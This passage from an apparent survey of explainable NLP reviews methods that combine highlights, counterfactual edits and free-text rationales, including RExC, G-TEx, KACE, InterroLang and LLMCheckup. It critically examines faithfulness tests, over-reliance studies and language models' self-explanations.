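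1. A selector gives every word a number between 0 and 1, and the words that get exactly 1 form the highlight. Here they are "men", "people", "bicycle race" and "riding bikes".
2. Each phrase in the highlight goes to a knowledge module, a language model trained to generate everyday facts about a phrase. It returns a large pool of facts.
3. A second selector keeps the relevant ones, such as "bicycle race requires bikes" and "men are people".
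4. A text generator receives these facts together with the original input and writes the free-text rationale.
5. A predictor receives the generator's internal representation of that text, again with the original input, and outputs the label.

The highlighted words "bicycle race" and "riding bikes" identify the relevant text, but the label follows only if one knows that people in a bicycle race ride bikes, which the two facts supply.

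No one tells the selectors which words or facts to choose. Majumder and colleagues train them together with the text generator and the predictor, using correct labels and human-written explanations, and leave the knowledge module unchanged. To keep the highlight short, they add a penalty:

λ₀ Σ zᵢ + λ₁ Σ |zᵢ − zᵢ₊₁|

Here zᵢ is the number for word i. The first term adds λ₀ for every selected word, and the second adds λ₁ for every switch between selected and unselected words. Selecting two neighbouring words in the middle of a sentence gives a penalty of 2λ₀ + 2λ₁, while selecting two separated words gives 2λ₀ + 4λ₁. The penalty therefore favours phrases like "bicycle race", which also make better queries than scattered words.

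As a side effect, this training teaches the selector to mark words that help the generator imitate human explanations, as well as words that help predict the label. RExC's highlights matched human ones better than those of earlier models did, and Majumder and colleagues suggest that the explanations are one reason. A closer match makes the highlights more plausible, but not necessarily more faithful.

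### Ratings with parts of the model removed

For each model and data set, Majumder and colleagues asked people whether each of 250 free-text rationales justified the answer. "Yes" counted as 1, "weak yes" as 2/3, "weak no" as 1/3 and "no" as 0. The table shows the scores out of 100 for three tasks: spotting which of two sentences violates common sense (ComVE), natural language inference (e-SNLI), and multiple-choice questions about everyday life (CoS-E). WT5, the best earlier system, is a language model with 11 billion parameters that writes a label and an explanation without a highlight or a knowledge module.

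| Source of the free-text rationale | ComVE | e-SNLI | CoS-E |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 91.6 | 98.1 | 84.8 |
| WT5 | 67.7 | 85.3 | 73.0 |
| RExC | 87.3 | 94.9 | 87.4 |
| RExC without selection among the facts | 84.4 | 92.8 | 85.0 |
| RExC without the highlight | 67.2 | 83.4 | 66.7 |
| RExC without highlight or knowledge | 66.6 | 82.9 | 65.9 |

Removing the highlight lowered scores by between 11 and 21 points, and also removing the knowledge lowered them by less than one point more. The knowledge module evidently helps little unless something selects the phrases for it to look up. However, none of these versions kept the highlight and removed only the knowledge, so we can't tell how much of RExC's lead comes from the highlight alone.

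For a CoS-E question about a bored person at home, for example, RExC highlighted "boredom", "house" and "music", retrieved the fact that music alleviates boredom, and generated "Music can alleviate boredom when you are alone at home." The earlier system generated only "People listen to music."

The raters saw only explanations of correct answers and judged whether the text justified the answer, so their scores measure plausibility. A model could score highly just by imitating human explanations. A variant of RExC trained without human explanations partly addresses this concern. It presents the selected facts as the explanation and scored 65.8, 88.3 and 83.4 on the three tasks, ahead of WT5 on two of them.

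The model's accuracy depended much less on the highlight and the knowledge. RExC answered 97.2, 92.9 and 83.6 per cent of the questions correctly with them, and 96.0, 92.2 and 80.8 per cent without them. The small difference doesn't prove that the full model ignores them, but it makes it more important to test whether they explain its predictions faithfully.

Majumder and colleagues ran several tests of whether free-text rationales are faithful. In one, they removed the input words that mattered most to the label and measured whether the rationale became less useful for predicting the label. They also removed the words that mattered most to the rationale and measured the loss in label accuracy. Both losses were larger than after removing random words. In another test, they added random noise to the internal representation of the input, and the label and the rationale became unstable at about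 the same noise level. They present passing these tests as necessary for faithfulness, but not as proof of it. Two outputs that share an input may well degrade together even if neither depends on the other.

The highlights were evaluated for comprehensiveness and sufficiency, but with the model retrained after each deletion. On e-SNLI, accuracy fell by 45 points when the highlighted words were removed and by 11 when random words were removed. Retraining avoids testing a model on broken sentences unlike those it was trained on. But the result shows that a newly trained model needs the highlighted words to do the task, not that the original model used them.

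The same test on the selected facts gave a loss of 49 points on e-SNLI. This is hard to reconcile with the loss of just 0.7 points for the version with no highlights or knowledge. Perhaps the irrelevant facts that remained misled the retrained model. In that case, the 49-point loss is weak evidence of how much RExC's predictor needed the relevant facts.

### Adding a word and looking for it in the text

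The most common test in later work is the insertion test, which the first section illustrated with the word "Finnish". It comes from *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023). In the paper's example, the premise describes a man in a black suit playing an instrument in a symphony orchestra, and the hypothesis is "A tall person in a suit". The model answered "neutral". Inserting "blue" before "suit" changed the answer to "contradiction", but the model's explanation, "A man is not a tall person", didn't mention "blue".

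Atanasova and colleagues trained an editor, modelled on the one in MiCE, to find such words. It tries four candidate insertions at each of four positions, making 16 altered inputs per text. They also tried inserting random adjectives before nouns and random adverbs before verbs. A program searches the new explanation for the inserted words. A manual check of 800 cases found no paraphrases the program had missed.

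They applied the test to four designs built on T5-base, a small language model. With the worst design on each data set, they found failures for 37 per cent of all inputs on e-SNLI, 52 per cent on ComVE and 59 per cent on CoS-E. These figures don't estimate how many explanations are unfaithful overall, because a more thorough search for insertions would find more failures, and inputs whose label never changes can't fail.

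Atanasova and colleagues' second test builds a new input from the explanation. One model labelled a pair of sentences "neutral" and explained that "people are talking does not mean they are having a chat". The researchers made "People are talking" the premise and "They are having a chat" the hypothesis, and the model answered "entailment" instead of the "neutral" its reason was supposed to justify. On ComVE, between 23 and 40 per cent of explanations failed this test, depending on the design. The test could be applied to fewer than half of the e-SNLI inputs because it relies on explanations that follow familiar sentence patterns.

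An explanation that passes the insertion test mentions one word that made a difference, but it may also give false reasons, since the test penalizes only omissions. A model that copied its whole input into every explanation would always pass. Failing the test isn't conclusive either, because Atanasova and colleagues acknowledge that an inserted word might change the label by shifting the model's attention to other words, which would then be the better explanation. They assume this is rare.

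In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) developed a test that can also detect false reasons. A language model changes whole concepts in a question, such as a patient's symptom, and a statistical model estimates how much each change affects the answers. The researchers then compare the concepts that affected the answers with those that the explanation implies were influential. On medical questions, they found that some explanations were misleading about which evidence had influenced the answer.

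Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, are among the critics who think that such tests measure only consistency. Their alternative, as Sun describes it, compares the input words that contribute to the answer with those that contribute to the explanation. This makes saliency maps part of the test, so its results are no more reliable than the maps.

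### G-TEx: highlights as a graph

In *Graph-Guided Textual Explanation Generation Framework*, Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2024) present G-TEx, which uses highlights without a knowledge module. They first train a language model to predict labels only. They then extract highlights from its attention weights, which control how strongly the model draws on each token when it processes the others. The highlights can be single tokens, pairs of tokens from the two parts of the input, or pairs of phrases.

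Next, they turn the highlight into a graph in which every token is a point and lines connect the highlighted ones. Suppose the premise says that a woman is asleep and the hypothesis that she is giving a sign to a camera. If the highlight contains "asleep" and "giving", a line joins the two words. A second language model, with an added layer that reads this graph, learns to produce a label and a free-text rationale. In the main version, the layer updates the list of numbers hᵥ that represents token v:

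hᵥ′ = σ(W[hᵥ ⊕ mean of hᵤ over the neighbours u of v])

The symbol ⊕ joins two lists, W contains weights learned in training, and σ is a simple non-linear function. The numbers for "asleep" therefore include information from "giving" before the model starts writing, which should make it easier for the model to write that nobody can do both at once.

Yuan and colleagues tested G-TEx on T5-large and BART-large, two models that encode the whole input before generating text. They ran the insertion test with 16 random adjectives per input and counted an input as a failure if the explanation left out the inserted word in at least one case where the label changed. They report that G-TEx reduced unfaithfulness by up to 12.18 percentage points. The table gives their results for single-token highlights. The share of inputs whose label changed is calculated from the other two columns.

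| Model and data | Version | Label changed (%) | Failures among those (%) | Failures among all inputs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, e-SNLI | Ordinary training | 37 | 47.7 | 17.7 |
| T5, e-SNLI | G-TEx | 33 | 33.8 | 11.1 |
| BART, e-SNLI | Ordinary training | 39 | 57.7 | 22.5 |
| BART, e-SNLI | G-TEx | 33 | 44.7 | 14.8 |
| T5, ComVE | Ordinary training | 75 | 92.4 | 69.0 |
| T5, ComVE | G-TEx | 64 | 90.5 | 57.5 |
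| BART, ComVE | Ordinary training | 77 | 91.1 | 70.5 |
| BART, ComVE | G-TEx | 66 | 87.9 | 58.3 |

The 12.18-point drop in failures comes from BART on ComVE, and most of it is unrelated to the explanations. Inserting an adjective changed G-TEx's labels less often, so there were fewer chances to fail. If the labels had changed as often as before, failures would have fallen by only about 2.5 points. Nearly nine in ten of the inputs whose label changed still produced a failure.

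The improvement on e-SNLI is more convincing. About 5 of the 6.6 points for T5 come from a lower failure rate among inputs whose label changed. Steadier labels also lower that rate somewhat, because an input with two label changes has fewer chances to fail than one with ten.

The graph also did better than a plain list of the important tokens. When Yuan and colleagues appended that list to the input as text and trained T5 on it, the failure rate on e-SNLI was 43.6 per cent, compared with 33.8 per cent for the graph. Neither of their two baselines used a graph of random words. That comparison would be useful because random words helped a language model more than important ones did in the iFlip experiments.

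The other results are mixed. On ComVE, T5 had more failures among all inputs when trained with token pairs or phrase pairs than with ordinary training. On ECQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, T5 improved by a few points, but BART failed on every input whose label changed, with or without G-TEx. Human raters noticed little difference on e-SNLI, where the score for avoiding redundancy rose from 5.86 to at most 5.95 out of 7.

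### Giving highlights to large language models

RExC and G-TEx both require training, and Yuan and colleagues deferred work on models that simply predict the next token, as most large language models do. Wang and Atanasova (2025) use such models unchanged in *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations*. The model first answers a question and explains its answer. It then receives feedback and revises the explanation, up to three times, while the answer stays the same.

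In the most successful version, the feedback is a list of the five input words that mattered most to the answer according to the model's attention weights. An answer may consist of several tokens, so the program scores each input token xᵢ for each answer token yⱼ and adds up the absolute values:

aᵢ = Σⱼ |Attribution(xᵢ, yⱼ)|

It then adds the scores of tokens that belong to the same word. Absolute values prevent positive and negative scores from cancelling out. But as in MiCE, they also remove the sign, so the model might present a word that counted against the answer as a reason for it.

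Wang and Atanasova tested four models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Falcon families, on 1,000 questions from each of three data sets. Across 20 insertions per question, the share of explanations omitting a word that had changed the answer fell from 54.81 to 36.02 per cent on average. The revision doesn't change the answer, so this improvement, unlike much of G-TEx's, can't come from steadier labels.

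The result could still come partly from quoting more of the input. Some ComVE questions contain only about a dozen words, and five words picked at random from twelve would include the inserted word 42 per cent of the time. This effect should be smaller for longer inputs. None of the baselines gave the model a list of random words, so the result doesn't show how much the attention weights contributed.

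Sun describes a related method, CLUE, which explains why a model is uncertain about a claim in fact-checking. It finds pairs of phrases in the claim and the evidence that agree or conflict, and guides a language model to write about them. One version puts the phrases into the prompt. Another increases the model's attention to them as it writes. The second version's explanations were more faithful, by a measure that relates mentions of an inserted word to the change in the model's uncertainty, but people found the first version's more helpful. Sun suggests that prose that closely follows the extracted phrases is less helpful because the phrases are fragmentary and omit context that readers want.

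### When the highlight is wrong

All these methods rely on the highlight being correct, and prose can make a bad highlight more convincing. Suppose "dull" determined the label of "The film is dull, slow and long", but the highlight marks only "long". A knowledge module may then add that long films tire their audience, and the text generator will turn this into a sensible sentence. A reader who might have been suspicious of the heat map alone probably wouldn't be suspicious of the sentence.

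Sun reports evidence that such errors are common enough to matter. In one set of experiments, language models answered questions from documents that contradicted one another or what the models had learned in training. Each answer showed which document the model had used, so the researchers could check whether saliency methods identified that document. Attention weights and Integrated Gradients did this poorly. The position of the relevant passage and the length of the text also affected all the methods tested. Both G-TEx and the best version of Wang and Atanasova's method rely on attention weights. Yuan and colleagues chose attention weights because an earlier comparison had found them more faithful than other methods. A method can therefore do well on the usual tests and still fail to show where an answer came from. Sun also found that incomplete phrase pairs in CLUE led to incomplete explanations.

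Training a model on highlights could make errors in the highlights permanent. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes training language models on explanations built from the single word that a saliency method ranks highest. The paper calls these explanations "pseudo-faithful", which is accurate because the truly faithful explanations are unknown. If the method picks the wrong word, the model learns to repeat the mistake in its own explanations.

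RExC has an advantage here because it can show its highlight and selected facts alongside the text. A reader who sees "long" marked, followed by a fact about long films, can at least tell where the sentence came from and test the word's effect by changing it. People also rated the explanations slightly higher when the facts were included. But the steps don't show whether the selector marked the words that the predictor used.

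### Which model does the text explain?

RExC cannot explain why an existing classifier rejected a comment, because it is a separately trained model that draws on outside knowledge the classifier may never have had. Even if RExC gives the same label, it may do so for other reasons. G-TEx has a further complication, since its highlights explain the first model's label while its text accompanies the second model's label, and the two labels can differ.

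Majumder and colleagues answer that RExC is meant to replace another model, not explain it. Its predictor receives a representation of the free-text rationale, so the explanation is part of how RExC reaches its label. They add that explanations produced after the fact for a fixed model have known weaknesses, and that users lose little by switching to RExC because it matched or came close to the best accuracy on all the text tasks.

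This is a good answer for someone who is still choosing a model, if RExC's predictions depend on its explanations. The design doesn't guarantee that, because the predictor also receives the original input and can base its label on that alone. The text generator also passes the predictor a set of internal numbers, which may contain information that isn't in the sentence the reader sees.

Atanasova and colleagues' results add to this doubt. Two of their four designs used a separate predictor that received both the input and a generated explanation, much as RExC's does. These designs were not consistently more faithful than the others, and one had the 59 per cent failure rate on CoS-E. Generating the explanation before the prediction was therefore not enough to make the designs consistently more faithful, though RExC might do better because it also has highlights and a knowledge module, which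 their models lacked.

A stricter design would let the predictor read only the sentence shown to the reader, so the label would have to depend on those words. But the generator could learn to write the label into the sentence, as in "so the review is negative", and the real decision would then come before the explanation.

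## Systems that offer all three kinds

RExC produces a highlight and a free-text rationale but never edits the input. A few systems also edit the input to make a counterfactual, so they offer all three kinds. Some generate the explanations in a chain, using each one to produce the next. Others are dialogue systems that keep the three kinds separate and let users ask for the one they want.

### KACE: from key phrases to "why not?"

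Chen, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *KACE*, built a chain for natural language inference that explains why a classifier chose one label and not another. In their example, the premise is "A woman and a young child are making sculptures out of clay", the hypothesis is "A man and woman painting on canvas", and the label is "contradiction". KACE goes through four steps:

1. A highlighter marks "young child", "making sculptures" and "clay" in the premise, and "man", "painting" and "canvas" in the hypothesis.
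2. A program replaces marked phrases with more general or more specific ones from WordNet, a database of relations between words. The classifier labels each edited pair, and the program keeps those that get a different label. For "neutral", it arrives at the hypothesis "A child and a woman make something".
3. The program looks up the marked phrases in a dictionary and in ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts. It finds, for instance, that sculpture is a type of art.
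4. Two versions of the language model GPT-2 receive the original pair, the edited pair and the facts. One explains why the label is "contradiction", and writes that making sculptures is different from painting on canvas. The other explains why the label is not "neutral", and writes that making sculptures out of clay is a type of art.

Several edited pairs may pass the check in the second step. To choose among them, KACE minimizes a loss:

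L = L_valid + λ₁ L_dist + λ₂ L_div

L_valid is large if the classifier does not give the candidates the intended label. L_dist grows with the candidates' distance from the original, and L_div falls as they differ more from one another. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ weight the last two terms. KACE keeps one edited pair for each alternative label.

Chen and colleagues trained the highlighter, which is separate from the classifier, on words that people had marked as the reason for a label. It therefore predicts what a person would mark, which makes the highlight plausible, but the classifier may have used other words. The highlight also doesn't depend on the alternative label. Nine of the ten words that KACE most often removed to turn "entailment" into "neutral" were also among the ten it most often removed to turn "entailment" into "contradiction".

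The final sentence of the example is a poor answer to its question. "Neutral" means that the hypothesis could be true or false if the premise is true, and sculpture being art doesn't rule that out. A person would label the edited pair "entailment", because a woman and a child who are making sculptures are making something. If the classifier really labelled this pair "neutral", the edit has exposed a mistake that the prose does not mention.

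Two annotators judged whether explanations of 100 test pairs gave enough essential information for the label. KACE scored 90.5 per cent, compared with 88.5 for LIREx and 81.5 for NILE, two earlier systems that explain only why a label applies. KACE's two-point lead over LIREx could easily be due to chance.

Chen and colleagues also trained a new classifier on the sentence pairs with the explanations added. Its test accuracy was 91.9 per cent, compared with 91.1 without explanations and 92.2 with explanations written by people. The table shows the results of removing parts of the chain.

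| Version | Development set (%) | Test set (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full chain | 91.5 | 91.9 |
| Random words replaced instead of highlighted ones | 91.0 | 91.5 |
| No counterfactuals | 91.4 | 91.6 |
| No outside knowledge | 91.2 | 91.3 |
| No explanations | 91.3 | 91.1 |

On the development set, two of the incomplete chains did worse than no explanations, so differences of this size are probably mostly noise. Accuracy is also a doubtful measure of an explanation's quality. Schuff, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Does External Knowledge Help Explainable Natural Language Inference?*, found that even large differences in automatic scores did not show up in people's ratings of the explanations. Chen and colleagues conclude that contrastive explanations can be more faithful, but neither of their evaluations measures faithfulness.

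### Starting from the reasons

Bhattacharjee, Moraffah and colleagues (2023), in *Towards LLM-guided Causal Explainability for Black-box Text Classifiers*, put the steps in a different order, with the reasons first and the edit last. A large language model carries out every step. In the first prompt, they give the model a text and the label that a classifier gave it, and ask for the "latent features" that caused the label, such as tone or ambiguity. In the second, they ask which words express those features. In the third, they ask for an edit that changes as few of these words as possible and gives the text a different label. For "The film is dull, slow and long", the model might name tedium, pick out "dull" and "slow", and replace them with "gripping" and "brisk".

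The latent features are a list of phrases, so they only outline a free-text rationale. But this chain ends with an edit that can be checked, unlike the unchecked prose that KACE ends with.

The researchers tested the method on 250 texts from each of three data sets, with DistilBERT, a small relative of BERT, as the classifier. GPT-4's edits changed the label of 98 per cent of film reviews, 85 per cent of news articles and 70 per cent of inference pairs. With an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, the figures were 97 per cent for reviews, 37 per cent for news and 39 per cent for inference. GPT-4 did better on news partly because it rewrote the articles more heavily. The similarity in meaning between original and edited articles was 0.63 for GPT-4 and 0.88 for the older model.

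Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether the early steps helped by removing them. With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, success on film reviews fell from 86 to 79 per cent without the latent features, and to 59 per cent without the word list as well. With text-davinci-003, it fell only from 97 to 95 per cent. The steps evidently helped a model that struggled to produce working edits. The listed words may not have mattered to the classifier, however, since random words also helped in the iFlip experiments, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not try random words.

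The latent features are even harder to trust, because the language model saw only one text and one label and knew nothing else about the classifier. One inference pair describes a woman with a big grin and claims that she has been shot. GPT-4's features for the label "contradiction" include "inconsistency in text" and "contradiction in events", which restate the label, and "negative sentiment", which is a real claim about the classifier. A contradiction with no unpleasant content could test that claim, but the researchers only looked through a few lists from successful edits and judged them informative. They also left out every text that DistilBERT had mislabelled, so the results don't show how well the method explains mistakes.

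### Contrast without an edited input

A system can also explain "why this and not that?" without changing the input. Paranjape, Michael and colleagues (2021), in *Prompting Contrastive Explanations for Commonsense Reasoning Tasks*, worked with questions that have two possible answers. In one, somebody has a bag of peanuts and raisins, wants the sweeter snack, and eats one of the two. A language model fills in templates such as "P are __ while Q are __", which could give "Peanuts are salty while raisins are sweet". A second language model then scores each answer together with each explanation:

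φ(c, a, e) = (1/k) log P(c_a ⊕ e)

Here c_a is the question text with answer a filled in, e is the explanation, ⊕ joins the two, and k is the length of the joined text. The method picks the answer with the highest total score over all explanations.

The templates came from people's own explanations. In a pilot study, ten annotators explained their answers to 100 questions without instructions about form. They explicitly contrasted the two answers in 76 per cent of cases in Winogrande, a fill-in-the-blank data set, and 64 per cent in PIQA, a data set on practical physical knowledge.

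The method produces only one kind of explanation, a free-text rationale that contains a contrast. The researchers say it does not construct counterfactual inputs. The contrasts raised the model's accuracy without any training on the tasks, from 54.8 to 60.3 per cent on Winogrande and from 62.6 to 73.4 per cent on PIQA. People found 43 per cent of the Winogrande explanations helpful, compared with 23 per cent for an earlier method that generates clarifying questions and answers. But they also judged only 43 per cent factually correct, even though the sample came from questions that the model answered correctly only with the explanations.

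The contrast allows a simple test of faithfulness. Paranjape and colleagues swapped the two answers within each explanation, giving sentences like "Raisins are salty while peanuts are sweet". If the model always followed the contrast, it would reverse all its answers, and its accuracy on Winogrande would fall from 60.3 to 39.7 per cent. Accuracy fell only to 57.6 per cent. A full reversal was unlikely, because people thought that only two-thirds of the swapped explanations favoured the other answer, but such a small drop still suggests that the model often ignored the contrast.

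A further test used a version trained for Winogrande, with the two answers replaced by meaningless placeholders. Accuracy was 63.2 per cent without explanations and 70.4 per cent with them. The explanations therefore contain information that the model can use when the answers are hidden, though it may not need them when it sees the whole question.

### How an error passes down a chain

An edit can change the label even if the highlight is wrong. For example, a highlight might mark only "film" in "The film is dull", and the editor might replace that word with "masterpiece". In a chain like KACE, a language model would then explain the difference between the two texts. It might write that the review is negative rather than positive because the reviewer saw an ordinary film rather than a masterpiece. This explanation is fluent and the edit did change the label, but the explanation omits "dull",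 the only word that mattered for the original label.

Checking the label after each edit prevents some of these errors. If the editor had written "The movie is dull", the label would have stayed negative and the program would have rejected the edit. But a program that keeps trying replacements for the wrong word may eventually find one that changes the label by itself. That edit passes the check but reveals little about the original output.

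KACE's own example may contain such an error. The edit changes "painting on canvas" to "make something", but it also changes "man" to "child", which is neither more general nor more specific. There is no man in the premise, so this second change could have altered the label. NILE's explanation for the contradiction was "Women are not men" and LIREx's was "A young child is not a man", while KACE's mentioned only sculpture and painting.

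Testing the classifier on two more hypotheses, "A child and a woman painting on canvas" and "A man and woman make something", would help settle the matter. If only the first changed the label, KACE's explanation would be about an irrelevant change. A chain could run such tests automatically before it generates any prose.

Errors also accumulate. If each of three steps were right 90 per cent of the time and their errors were independent, all three would be right only 73 per cent of the time. Ratings like those for KACE wouldn't reveal this, because they measure plausibility.

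### Asking for one explanation at a time

A dialogue system avoids passing errors from one explanation to the next, because each answer comes directly from its own method. *Mediators* (Feldhus, Ravichandran and Möller, 2022) argues for such systems on the grounds that users need both free-text rationales, which are convincing but may create unwarranted trust, and other methods, which can be more faithful but are harder to read. Showing everything at once would overwhelm people, but a conversation can provide one short explanation at a time and let the user decide what to ask next.

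They illustrate this with the phrase "the year's best and most unpredictable comedy", which a classifier labels positive.

| Question | Kind of explanation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which words matter most? | Saliency map | "Best" and "unpredictable" |
| What would a generated explanation be? | Free-text rationale | "Unpredictable comedies are funny." |
| What is a valid opposite example? | Counterfactual | Changing "best" to "worst" and "unpredictable" to "predictable" |
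| What would break the prediction? | Adversarial example | Changing "best" to "finest" makes it negative |

An adversarial example is an edit that makes a classifier wrong, here by replacing a word with a synonym. The first three answers are consistent and suggest that the classifier recognises praise, but the fourth shows that it depends on the particular word "best". Feldhus and colleagues therefore propose that users form a hypothesis from the saliency map and the free-text rationale, then test it on edited inputs. Users could also ask which words favour one label over another, a contrast that an ordinary saliency map doesn't show.

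*Explanations as Dialogues* (2026) later made the same case, describing explanations that are faithful but "conversationally inert" because they can't adapt to a reader or invite a follow-up question.

*InterroLang* (Feldhus, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applies much of this plan to three BERT-type classifiers, one each for answering yes-or-no questions, detecting offensive tweets and classifying lines of dialogue. A small language model, the parser, translates the user's question into a command. It turns "Which tokens are most important?" into a request for a saliency map and "How do you flip the prediction?" into a request for a counterfactual. Another program carries out the command and puts the result into a template. The saliency map comes from Integrated Gradients and the counterfactual from an editor called Polyjuice. A separate language model, Dolly, writes the free-text rationale in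 advance from the text and the label, so the rationale depends on Dolly rather than on the classifier's internals.

The best parser translated between 79 and 84 per cent of study participants' questions correctly, depending on the classifier. A parsing error can mislead users by giving them an accurate answer to a different question. InterroLang asks for clarification if several commands seem about equally likely, but this doesn't help when the parser rates a wrong command as much more likely than the others.

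Ten student research assistants from the researchers' institute tried the system and rated individual answers. In a second study, six people guessed a classifier's output after seeing explanations in random order. They could guess at any point or ask for another explanation first. The table gives the results for the three main kinds of explanation, using the smallest counts that fit the published percentages.

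| Kind | Rated correct (%) | Rated helpful (%) | Right guesses after seeing it | Judged helpful for the guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | 56 | 42 | 32 of 35 | 29 of 35 |
| Counterfactual | 40 | 27 | 17 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Free-text rationale | 62 | 63 | 18 of 19 | 13 of 19 |

The low ratings for counterfactuals are due more to the editor, Polyjuice, than to counterfactual explanations in general, because Polyjuice often failed to find any edit that changed the label. People rated the saliency map as helpful more often when they had to predict an output than when they judged the map on its own.

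The study by Feldhus and colleagues can't support their conclusion that people predict outputs more reliably after a dialogue than after a single explanation, because no group saw a single explanation or none at all. People typically looked at about four explanations before guessing, and each guess counted towards every explanation they had used, so the figures don't isolate the effect of any one kind. Four of the six participants had also co-written the paper. The number of explanations they looked at suggests that they found one insufficient, but people who had built the system might want to try more of it anyway.

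*LLMCheckup* (Wang, Anikina and colleagues, 2024) simplifies the design by using a single language model to interpret the question, perform the task being explained, and write the counterfactuals and free-text rationales. Saliency maps come from a separate toolkit with access to the model's internals. After showing a saliency map, the system may suggest looking at a free-text rationale. Users can also test an explanation on their own text.

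The main technical advance is a two-step parsing method. The model first picks the type of command from a complete list, then receives a second prompt with examples of that command and fills in the details. On 119 test questions, this raised the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model from 56 to 85 per cent. The best model, with 70 billion parameters, reached 88 per cent.

Wang and colleagues also tested how well the models paraphrase a text without changing its label, but they did not evaluate the counterfactuals or free-text rationales, and they left a user study for later. They consider it crucial for faithfulness that the model explains itself, whereas in InterroLang, Dolly writes about a different model. Having the model explain itself removes one source of error, but its explanation may still be inaccurate.

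### Conversation and over-reliance

The best evidence on how conversational explanations affect people comes from studies of other prediction tasks, such as loan decisions. Even there, few studies have compared conversation with another way of presenting explanations, according to a review cited in *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026).

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 306 people. Participants read a loan applicant's eleven-feature profile and decided whether the applicant was creditworthy, then saw a model's prediction and could change their decision. Some chose which explanations to view on a dashboard, and others explored them through a conversation. Both interfaces offered five methods, including SHAP scores, the smallest change that would reverse the prediction, and a tool for testing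 how changes to the profile affected the prediction. In another version, language models powered the conversation, so participants could ask questions in their own words and got more polished answers.

Conversation improved understanding and trust only slightly compared with the dashboard. Users of both interfaces relied on the model too much, and the version with language models made this worse. He and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people overestimate how well they understand something because they have received an explanation. Well-written answers may strengthen the illusion by making the explanations seem more plausible.

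*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports a similar pattern among people using an AI system to detect intrusions into drone systems. The table shows how often they agreed with the system, how often they switched from a wrong answer to the system's correct one, and how often they kept a correct answer when the system was wrong.

| Condition | Agreed with the system | Switched to a right answer | Kept a right answer |
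|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.74 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Dashboard | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Conversation | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.11 |

Both interfaces helped people accept good advice but also made them much more likely to accept bad advice. When participants using the conversational interface had the correct answer and the system gave a wrong one, they kept their own only about a tenth of the time. Their decisions were no more accurate overall than with the dashboard. Trust ratings were almost the same for the conversation (4.23) and the dashboard (4.20), so they would not have revealed the difference.

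Over-reliance may depend on what people know about the model. Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, asked 42 people to predict hourly bicycle rentals with help from a model deliberately trained on too little data. It predicted, for example, that more people would hire bicycles in high winds. All participants saw plots of how each feature affected the model's predictions. Half could ask a language model about the plots, and the rest had a fixed list of questions and answers. Everyone practised on sixteen cases, half of which the model predicted badly, and saw the correct number after each prediction.

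Participants then made new predictions without either form of assistance. They were off by 99 rentals on average, compared with 121 for the model. They correctly answered 48 per cent of questions about how the model worked (guessing would give 20 per cent) and 33 per cent of questions about where it went wrong (guessing would give 17 per cent). The two groups did equally well on all three measures. The results are preliminary, and with about 21 people in each group, the study could have detected only a large difference. Participants also made only modest use of the assistance.

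These participants did not follow the model blindly. Kruschel and colleagues had told them it was imperfect, and they had seen some of its errors in the practice cases. But since everyone had plots, feedback and some form of assistance, the experiment can't show which of these helped. Some participants may instead have relied on what they already knew, such as that few people cycle in a gale.

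## When a language model writes all three explanations of itself

In LLMCheckup, a language model writes the free-text rationale and the counterfactual for its own output, while a separate toolkit computes the saliency map. A user can also skip the toolkit and ask a model for all three explanations. After a model has labelled "The film is dull, slow and long" as negative, the user can ask it which words mattered most, how to edit the review so that it would answer "positive", and what its reasons were. The model might list "dull" and "slow", write "The film is gripping, brisk and long", and add a sentence about bored viewers. This method needs no gradients, trained editor or access to the model's internals, so it can be used even with models that companies offer only as an online service.

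But nothing in this procedure ensures that the explanations reflect the computation that produced the label. A language model learns from many texts in which people justify such judgements, so it could guess that "dull" and "slow" make a review negative. If the label actually depended on something else, such as a star rating at the end, the model might still give the same three answers, because they are what a sensible reader would say.

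Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) point out in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* that a model could still produce accurate explanations by imitating human ones. If a model labels reviews and explains labels as people do, its explanations will fit its behaviour even if it has no information about its own workings. The explanations go wrong when the model departs from human judgement, which is also when a user most needs them.

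### Checking the word list and the edit

Anyone can test two of the three explanations by running the model again. In an example from Madsen and colleagues, Llama 2 rejects a candidate for a senior software job. They ask it to edit at most five words of the CV so that its answer would change, and it replaces a degree in biology with one in computer science. They then give it the edited CV in a new session and repeat the original question. Llama 2 now answers yes, so the edit is a counterfactual.

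The new session is essential because in the old one the model can see which answer the edit should produce. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) gave models school arithmetic problems and asked them to revise each problem so that it had a particular different answer. In one case, a Llama model had to change the answer from 16 to 25. It changed 2 pounds of jelly beans to 3, which makes the correct answer 22, and in a new session it answered 26. Gemma 2 27B gave the target answer to 6 per cent of its revised problems in a new session, compared with 85 per cent when it could still see the earlier conversation.

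Madsen and colleagues ask the model to list the words it needs to determine the sentiment. To check the list, a program replaces those words with a redaction marker, and the model classifies the text again in a new session, with "unknown" as one of the permitted answers. The list passes if the model answers "unknown". If the model still answers "negative" when the listed words, such as "dull" and "slow", are missing, the list was incomplete. However, a text with gaps may look unclassifiable whichever words are missing, so it would help to redact the same number of other words for comparison.

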